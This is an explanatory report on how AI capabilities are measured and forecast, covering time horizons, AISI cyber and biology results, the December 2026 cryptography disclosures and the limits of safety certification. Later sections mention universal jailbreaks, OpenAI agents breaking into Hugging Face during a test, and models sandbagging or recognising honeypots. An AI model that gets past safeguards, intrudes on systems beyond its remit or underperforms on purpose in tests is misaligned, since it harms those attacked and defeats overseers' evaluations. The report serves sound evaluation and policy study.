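Suppose the best model today has a 2-hour horizon. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, the best model will have a 6.6-hour horizon in a year. If they double every four months, it will have a 16-hour horizon. After two years, the two forecasts are 22 hours and 128 hours, or about half a week and three weeks of work. Each rate fits some part of the record, and *Time Horizon 1.1* gives an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Forecasters have to decide how much of the past is still relevant, and a statistical interval around one fitted line doesn't account for the uncertainty in that choice.

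In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

Within two months she had concluded that this forecast was much too low, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She didn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate literally and was more impressed by the underlying results. The model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours.

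The work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra would be about 40 hours, at the top of her first range and well short of her second guess. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 to 100 hours takes nearly five months. The comparison is rough because newer models may already handle longer tasks and the November tasks differ from the ones she was forecasting. Still, it suggests that January's forecast relied too much on the slow trend, and that the correction may have gone too far. In April, Lee extended a doubling time of six or seven months and expected week-long tasks some time in 2027.

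Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. This doesn't count against her forecast, because about nine in ten events given a 10% chance should not happen. One event can't show whether she is well calibrated.

### The AI Futures Project's record

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made more detailed predictions and checked them publicly. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described rapid progress towards AI that takes over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

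The AI Futures Project once called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In spring 2026, the group's members moved their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

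By August, the forecasters were less happy with time horizons as a basis for this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. People also disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and the answer could change a forecast enormously. The group therefore also began to use AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

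The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then came as a large surprise. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic, measured by an internal index built from benchmark results, had advanced about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

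Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will have AI researchers it would choose over the best human team working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

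The group reached its 2027 date using several methods, which gave different results. Extending the trend in AI's research judgment gives the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of its main model that matched the new 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. When it also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast moved later again. Several of the methods use information from the same company, so they are not fully independent.

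The November revision is sensible if METR's estimate is right, but that estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and if the true figure were 1.3, the August model's error would be much smaller. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nor can readers correct for a consistent bias in the group's forecasts, since *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025 and the August model underestimated it over the following three months.

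### Counting success on real research

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish, without help, the real work its researchers give them, a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed set of tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

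A measure like this can't saturate in the usual way, because researchers can always delegate harder work. Nobody had to simplify the tasks so that a program could grade them, either. But the mix of tasks can change. At those success rates, the average would be 52% if half the tasks were checks and half were coding. If researchers learned to delegate mostly checks, say 80%, the average would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. If they delegated more ambitious work instead, the average could fall even though the agents were no worse. The doubling since March is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much more capable they became.

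The level is much lower than METR's trend would suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example should succeed on about 90% of 3-hour tasks, nearly twice OpenAI's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at 80% reliability. Extrapolating METR's chart gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure is about 12 minutes. For the models that OpenAI used, the gap is 33-fold.

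Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. But part of the gap could come from tasks that no agent could have completed, perhaps because the researcher left out something essential. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon in the earlier example from 24 minutes to about 5, a large reduction but a factor of only five, not 33. Naam's multiples also rely on METR horizons inferred from another capability index, because METR hadn't measured those models directly.

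The rest of the gap probably reflects the difference between METR's tidy tasks and ordinary work. Researchers at Epoch AI, which publishes one of the main capability indices, tested six models on tasks from their own jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the researchers expect of an employee. A trend in success on a workplace's own tasks is a better guide to AI's future effect there than METR's trend, even if it covers only eight months and METR's covers seven years.

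## How do capability measurements help society prepare?

On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. It did so because two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built for hacking tests, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The network contained no deliberately planted flaws.

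Capability measurements rarely lead directly to advice. More often, several groups learn of a capability at different times, and the last to learn may have the most work to do.

| Who | What they learn, and when | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Results on its own models, before release | Delay release, restrict access, strengthen safeguards |
| Government testers and security agencies | Results on models they can access, often before release | Warn the developer, brief other agencies, issue advice |
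| Hospitals, banks and other operators | Official advice, usually without the details | Fix or replace vulnerable systems |
| The public and outside researchers | Published summaries, sometimes months later | Check the claims, press for action, adjust their own plans |

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is an example of the first row. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially have its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. For the second row, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings feed into daily dealings with AI companies, national security bodies and other countries.

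How early a warning comes also depends on the event it concerns. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the first existence of a capability, probably inside one company, from its wide deployment and from measurable change in society. The gaps between these stages could be long with earlier technologies, but the paper advises decision-makers not to count on long gaps for AI, partly because capable systems might speed up their own deployment. It also recommends basing security measures on the first stage, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it.

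### The adaptation buffer

The time between these stages is useful to defenders only if they know what is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but the attackers can't do it yet.

Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. A government can therefore follow the most advanced systems by watching a few huge computing centres, but stopping novices from getting help with an attack on the power grid is harder, because the model they need keeps getting smaller. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a good gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which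 a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

Toner concludes that trying to restrict such a capability forever would be invasive and ineffective. She would restrict it briefly and use the delay to prepare. Defenders could train the operators of power and water systems, build new models' skills into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should put more effort into adapting, alongside attempts to change what AI systems can do. It describes a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

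Whether a buffer is long enough depends on three quantities:

spare time = (date attackers can use the capability − date defenders learn of it) − time defenders need

Suppose a tester finds a new hacking capability in March, the company releases the model in May, and a freely downloadable model matches it in November. The buffer between the tester's discovery and the freely downloadable model is eight months. If hospitals need a year to replace the software at risk, they will finish four months late. If weak elicitation had kept the tester from finding the capability until July, they would finish eight months late.

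Testing can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. Toner favours better forecasts of specific capabilities and trials of how much models help people make biological weapons. Her buffer can therefore begin when defenders clearly see a capability coming, before any model has it.

The end of the buffer is harder to estimate. The usual measure is how long open models take to match closed ones, but attackers may also steal a closed model or use a jailbreak, a technique for getting past its safeguards. AISI has found a jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request in every system it has tested. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. For a skilled attacker, the buffer might end on the day of release. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. However,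 a large open model needs expensive hardware, which might delay attackers with little money.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides data on both ends of the buffer. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, but had shared its results mainly with companies and within government. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that progress was so fast that the public needed evidence too. AISI presents the results as a record of trends, not a forecast, and doesn't compare named models or companies.

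In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of "apprentice-level" cyber tasks, which need limited professional experience. Two years later they completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires an expert with over ten years' experience. The 50% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it was doubling at least every eight months.

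Models did less well on attacks with many stages. In one simulated network with nine flags to find, they increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two, even when AISI tested each flag separately.

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored up to 60% higher than the biologists in relative terms, which would be a score of about 61%. Models also beat experts at working out why an experiment had failed, by almost 90% in the best case.

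AISI also ran an uplift study, in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for people with a model than for people with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times higher would mean a success rate of 54% with the model.

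AISI used other organisations' data to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, counting the months until an open model matched each leading closed model. The lag was about four months on an index of mainstream benchmarks and at most eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests the two may differ because developers tune open models more heavily for mainstream benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks. Either way, a defender worried about long, autonomous attacks should give more weight to the eight-month figure. The lag cannot yet be measured for closed models that no open model has matched, so an average that left them out would be too short.

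Several of these findings soon went out of date. AISI later reported that the cyber time horizon was doubling every few months, faster than before. By spring 2026, two models had solved one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. In July, it found that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If hospitals still needed a year, they would have lost two or three months of a buffer that was already too short.

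AISI also tests ways of making the buffer longer. One is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data before releasing the model openly. In October 2026 the institute found that this worked for open protein models and mostly preserved their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. Testing a model right after release could therefore overestimate the buffer defenders would have.

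### The December 2026 cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies said that the new weaknesses don't affect the US standards for it. A day later, Britain's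 NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The problems in this test were unsolved, so a success was a discovery that an attacker could use, whereas a high score on an ordinary benchmark shows only that the model can find answers the tester already knows. The companies had to protect these findings, so they restricted access to them and did not publish their methods or the names of the algorithms.

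Anthropic had earlier been much more open. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to have followed a reasonable rule of publishing an attack when nothing yet depends on its target.

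#### Disclosure and delay

The secrecy makes it harder for organisations that can't replace everything at once to decide what to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) raises the concern that knowledge of where cryptography fails is becoming restricted to two companies and the officials they consult. The statement neither includes nor rules out the kind of mathematics that Bitcoin's signatures rely on, so Bitcoin owners could only guess whether they were affected.

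Naming the algorithms would have helped organisations set priorities, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. The main advice, to adopt the post-quantum standards, is the same whichever algorithms are weak. That makes a short period of secrecy easier to justify, though it becomes harder to justify as more organisations finish switching or others find the same flaws.

People argued separately about whether the research itself should slow down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials had been talking privately with the companies since the summer and had asked them to pause this work. One fear was that China might steal it. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

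The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the case itself supports her second point, because two companies made discoveries separately within months. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third group could probably find them too.

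Her argument doesn't address the fear of theft. An adversary could steal in two weeks a discovery that might take it two years to make. Whether a pause would help depends on how the risk of theft compares with the risk that others make the discovery first while defenders know nothing about it. The companies' decision to tighten security around their strongest models reduces the risk of theft without increasing the other risk.

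### When two sound results don't join up

The cryptography tests needed little interpretation, because a valid attack on an algorithm is a problem for everyone who uses it. With most capability results, though, a planner has to infer from a score what products might follow, how people would use them, and what benefit or harm would result.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that every step in such a chain can be well supported while the chain as a whole is not. If C₁ is the first inference and C₂ the second:

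good evidence for C₁ and good evidence for C₂ ⇏ good evidence for C₁ followed by C₂

Kane's account of validity already requires evidence at each step. Reynolds adds a method for checking that the conclusion of one step is the starting point of the next.

His main example uses two hypothetical studies. In the first, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the tester supplies the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers review memos drafted by an application that searches for cases itself, and they catch 99% of the invented citations. If the search misses a decisive case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos would be seriously defective, even though both results are true. Neither result would reflect these misses, because the first study involved no searching and the second counted only invented citations.

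To find such gaps, Reynolds compares five things at each join: the system, the rule for choosing cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here the system and the outcome both change, but calling everything "legal work" hides both changes.

A chain can fail even if all five match. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. System A, which has the higher benchmark score, makes 10 defective drafts, and system B makes 30. Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects, or 90%. Someone who applied that rate to both systems would expect 1 bad memo from A and 3 from B. But perhaps B's errors are all invented citations, which reviewers always catch, while A's are missing cases, of which they catch 6 in 10. Then A lets through 4 bad memos and B none. The correct calculation is

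P(bad memo | system) = P(bad draft | system) × P(reviewers miss it | bad draft, system)

and the 90% figure had left the system out of the last term.

Something like the first failure has happened. Reynolds cites an evaluation of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. Some sellers had advertised their tools as free of invented material because the tools searched trusted databases. Two leading companies' tools gave false or unsupported answers to more than 17% of queries.

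The most direct fix is to test the whole process where people will use it. In another invented case, a law firm checks 200 memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 on how much notice an employee should get. Review reduces defective memos from 38 to 1 in the first group, but only from 52 to 18 in the second. A firm that tolerates 3% defects could use the application for the first kind of request, where the upper 95% bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, and should reject it for the second. These results support the firm's decision, but they don't show that benchmark scores predict anything, because the firm tested only one system.

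We can read AISI's biology results in the same way. The institute has evidence that models write feasible protocols, that novices write better ones with a model's help, and that novices with a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though they may also have been more motivated. None of these studies measures whether a malicious novice could obtain the materials, avoid attention and finish a weapon. A government can still reasonably prepare before anyone tests this, because the harm would be so great and preparations such as screening DNA orders are cheap by comparison. Reynolds's standard of evidence also depends on what the evidence is used for, so a chain of evidence may justify a precaution even if it is too weak to support an estimate of the risk.

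### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, also ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test how using AI affects the work of 16 experienced programmers. They brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from early 2025.

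Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial's result doesn't contradict the good scores that models of that period got on programming benchmarks. A benchmark like SWE-bench measures whether an agent working alone can pass automatic tests, while the trial measured how long an expert with an assistant took to produce work that met the project's own standards. The system, the cases and the outcome in Reynolds's checklist were all different. The programmers' mistaken impressions are perhaps the more lasting finding, since many companies judge their AI tools by asking staff whether the tools save time.

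The 19% figure applies to a few people who knew their projects very well and used tools that are now obsolete. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and gave an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

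METR thought the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers wouldn't join if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If they held back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would understate AI's benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task had taken. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

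As the tools improved, it became harder to find people willing to work without them. Researchers can address this by paying participants more, randomising whole teams, or giving some people early access to a new model. All of these take time, and by the end of a six-month trial, the tools it tested have already been replaced. Benchmark results come out within days of a release but reflect actual use less closely. A company planning its hiring can use benchmarks as an early signal, then time its own staff's work before relying on any particular saving.

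### Can publishing results do harm?

Published results might help attackers choose their tools. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret and leaves models' names out of the *Trends Report*. But without those details, outsiders can't check the tasks for faults.

AISI named the open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in its July comparison on cyber tasks. A criminal could use the comparison to pick a model, but could also learn much the same by downloading both and trying them. A hospital is unlikely to do that, so the information is probably more useful to the hospital. This reasoning doesn't apply to the details of a test that reveals a working attack, as the cryptography tests might have.

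Results that don't help attackers can still mislead people. A reader who sees that AI beats PhD-level experts may think it could replace a biologist, but the experts scored only 38% on the questions. Readers may also underestimate AI because of the 19% slowdown, especially if they quote it as a fact about current tools. A publisher can prevent some of this by giving absolute scores, dates and test conditions next to the headline number. AISI does much of this, and warns that results from controlled tasks may not carry over to real use.

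The best evidence about alarm comes from early December 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) describes the frightening headlines that followed and the NSA's warning two days later, which seemed to confirm them. The attack and the warning concerned different algorithms.

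Openness about one finding and secrecy about the other both added to the confusion. The NSA hadn't explained whether its warning was connected to Anthropic's paper, and the NCSC had to tell journalists that it wasn't. In two US notices issued on the same day, the NSA alone described "a significant threat", while three agencies together found no immediate and widespread one. These statements could both be true of a flaw that is serious but hard to exploit, and saying so in one sentence would have revealed nothing to an attacker. Publishing less would not have prevented the alarm, because much of it arose when readers had to guess.

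### Knowing without acting

A warning is of little use to an organisation that can't or won't respond. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to AI that can find and exploit their long-standing weaknesses. Those organisations needed investment, which another capability test would not have provided.

Better information doesn't guarantee a quick response either. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Few organisations were better placed to know what those agents could do, but according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

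That August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging people to use the "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses with AI. In the clearest cases of action so far, the organisations that responded had done the measuring themselves or worked closely with those who had. OpenAI restricted its own model, and the two companies moved up their own encryption plans. It is less certain that two models solving a simulated network will lead a small hospital to patch its software within hours.

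These failures are a good argument against funding tests but not defences. They are a weaker argument against testing itself, because an organisation that would act on a warning still needs to receive one. A test result can also help someone inside the organisation win the budget for repairs. Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed, and she thinks society's chances are poor if several dangerous capabilities spread within a few years.

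Evaluators have put far more effort into measuring AI capabilities than into measuring how long defenders need to prepare, though both determine whether a buffer is long enough. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, identifies agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another, as the real measure of readiness in encryption. A bank could measure its agility by replacing the encryption in one working system and recording how many weeks that took.

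## How does testing to understand differ from testing to certify?

A hospital deciding whether to patch its software needs to know what models can do, and it loses little if it acts on an exaggerated warning. Before approving a particular model, a regulator needs to know what that model can't do, or will almost never do. Tests are much worse at showing this, and approving a model because of a falsely reassuring result can do great harm.

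Of the three motives for evaluation, understanding and assurance lead testers to the most different choices. Suppose a model gives correct drug doses except when the patient's weight is in pounds. A researcher trying to understand the model will vary the units, and may discover that it also ignores units in questions about cooking and fuel. An evaluator considering the model for hospital certification must decide whether the failure disqualifies it. If the developer retrains the model to fix the failure, the evaluator's earlier results apply only to the old version, which nobody will use.

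| | Testing to understand | Testing to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Claim at stake | Why the system succeeds or fails | The system stays within a stated limit under stated conditions |
| Choice of tasks | Tasks on which rival explanations predict different results | A sample of the intended use, plus the worst cases the tester can find |
| Cost of errors | A wrong theory, which later experiments may correct | A wrong pass may injure people; a wrong fail keeps a useful system from them |
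| Burden of proof | On whoever proposes the explanation | On whoever wants to release the system |
| When testing may stop | When the results separate the explanations | When the results meet a rule fixed in advance, until the system or its use changes |
| Openness | Publish the tasks so that others can repeat the experiment | Keep the tasks from the developer, and publish the method and verdict |
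| Independence of the tester | Useful, though replication can partly replace it | Essential, because the developer profits from a pass |

One set of results can serve both purposes, but rarely equally well. A researcher's best test items are often ones that few users would type, such as a short sum with many carries. If a certifier added them to the sample, they would distort the estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

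### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least once. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such results lower bounds on capability. The tester still has to rule out leaked answers and shortcuts, but she has a particular run to examine. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may only mean she elicited the ability poorly.

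Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. Treating the 5% as a limit would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

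They conclude that a failed attempt to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. As a general rule this goes too far, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some capability, and that her test would reveal it 80% of the time if so. If the model fails, then by Bayes' rule:

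P(capable | failed) = (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If the test would reveal the capability only 40% of the time, the answer is about 20%. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is best read as doubt that anybody knows which of these figures applies. Evaluators could estimate how often a test reveals a capability by training a known skill into a model, hiding it, and counting how often a second team brings it out. That team's success rate might not carry over to skills that nobody planted.

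### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a dangerous task 300 times, in independent trials, and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, then, any rate up to about 1% is compatible with the data. In a million uses, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 successes. The general rule for a test with no events is:

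upper 95% limit ≈ 3/number of trials

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials with no successes. With one success, she would need about 47,000 trials in all.

A researcher can often manage with far fewer trials than a certifier, because she wants to know whether a change matters and usually doesn't need to bound how often a rare event happens. Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 sums right when no carrying is needed and 4 of 20 when it is. The gap is more than six standard errors. Those forty trials are enough to show that carrying, or something that comes with it, affects accuracy, but they would be nearly useless for certifying the model as a calculator.

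The 3/n limit also requires the trials to be independent. If the 300 trials were ten attempts at each of 30 prompts, and the model's success depended almost entirely on the prompt, the tester would effectively have about 30 trials and a limit of about 10%.

More trials can't correct a sample that differs from real use. Suppose 2% of real requests are in a language that the tester left out, and the model gives dangerous help with half of those requests and no others. Its overall rate of dangerous help is 1%, but the tester could run a million trials in other languages without seeing a case.

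Malicious users are a further problem because they don't choose their requests at random. If a random attempt succeeds 1 time in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but someone with a reliable jailbreak needs only one or two. The failure rate over ordinary requests therefore doesn't measure the risk of misuse, and the tester has to search for failures as hard as an attacker would.

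### When finite tests can certify a capability

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) examines what a limited number of tests can prove about a model's behaviour on a whole family of tasks. The answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or every case.

Averages are the easier case. A tester can estimate a model's average performance from random samples without knowing anything about how the model works. The number of samples may become impractical if she wants a guarantee for many groups of users, or "environments", at once. Wu and colleagues prove that if the environments have nothing in common, she can do little better than test each one separately. If they overlap, she can draw one shared sample and reweight the results for each environment. The number of samples she needs is then, up to a constant:

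(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

Here m is the number of environments, ε is the error she will tolerate, and δ is the chance she accepts of exceeding that error in any environment. V, the "χ²-radius", measures how far the most unusual environment is from the best shared pool of items. It is zero if all the environments are identical.

For example, suppose 1,000 groups of users each ask a different half of the same large pool of questions, which makes V at most 1. To be 95% sure that all 1,000 accuracy estimates are within 5 points, the tester needs about 1,650 answers for each group. Testing the groups separately would take 1.65 million answers. But each question drawn from the pool has an even chance of belonging to any given group, so about 3,300 questions are enough for all the groups. With a million groups, she would need less than twice as many questions.

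Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows the whole task family, so the guarantee covers only environments that she can describe in advance. That assumption may be realistic for a model that answers questions about one company's products, but nobody knows the whole task family for a general chatbot.

Claims about every case are much harder to certify. If a program that adds pairs of ten-digit numbers gets all but a million of the 10²⁰ possible sums right, a tester who tries a billion random sums has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an error. Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. No method of choosing queries can reliably tell a perfect circuit from one with many errors without an enormous number of queries.

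A faulty program can be almost as small as a correct one, because hiding a block of errors takes only two comparisons, which check whether the input lies above one number and below another. Limiting the size of the circuit therefore doesn't rule out hidden errors, even if, as the usual reply to the look-up table objection holds, a complete table couldn't fit inside the model.

Wu and colleagues expect results similar to this theorem for neural networks, but they haven't proved them. The theorem rules out a method that works for *every* circuit of a given size, but it doesn't show that trained models contain hidden blocks of errors. A million errors among 10²⁰ sums would almost never affect an ordinary user, though they matter if somebody is looking for them or if a single error would be a disaster.

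A tester can do much better if she knows something about the system's structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of a parity function, which computes whether the number of 1s in certain positions of its input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if the tester knows that a system computes *some* parity function, each random input has an even chance of exposing a wrong one, and 20 inputs would miss it only about once in a million. Her tests can certify every case because she knew something before testing that connects the inputs she tried to those she didn't. Nobody has comparable knowledge about language models.

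### Misuse, autonomous models and models that don't exist yet

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that the limits of testing depend on the type of risk and on whether the model exists yet. Their position comes to roughly this:

| Risk | Existing model | Future model |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse the model | Evaluators can assess this in principle, if they find every dangerous use that attackers could find | Forecasts are unreliable, but tests between training and release could still catch the danger |
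| The model causes harm on its own | Tests can reveal bad behaviour but can't show that it is absent | Forecasts are unreliable, and harm could come during training or internal use |

When the concern is misuse, evaluators only need to find more of a model's capabilities than attackers do, not everything it could ever do. They can have an advantage because a developer can let them fine-tune the model and test versions without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's parameters or a thief steals them. With privileged access, evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they could match a well-funded state.

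A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out. It might also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on examples of good performance can counter this, but people have no such examples for a kind of attack that no human has invented. Some researchers instead use "honeypots", situations in which a model seems able to misbehave unobserved. A model that misbehaves in a honeypot is clearly unsafe, but one that doesn't may have recognised the test.

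The companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists what an evaluator has to assume before a reassuring result counts as evidence of safety. For an existing model, she must assume that she has considered every relevant route to harm, that failure on the test tasks implies failure on the dangerous ones, and that she has elicited the model's abilities well enough. Barnett and Thiergart think people might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, but they see no current way to do so for a model acting on its own.

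For future models, there are seven assumptions. Three are harder versions of the earlier ones. The other four are that certain "precursor" abilities must appear before the dangerous ones, that the gap between them is wide enough to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

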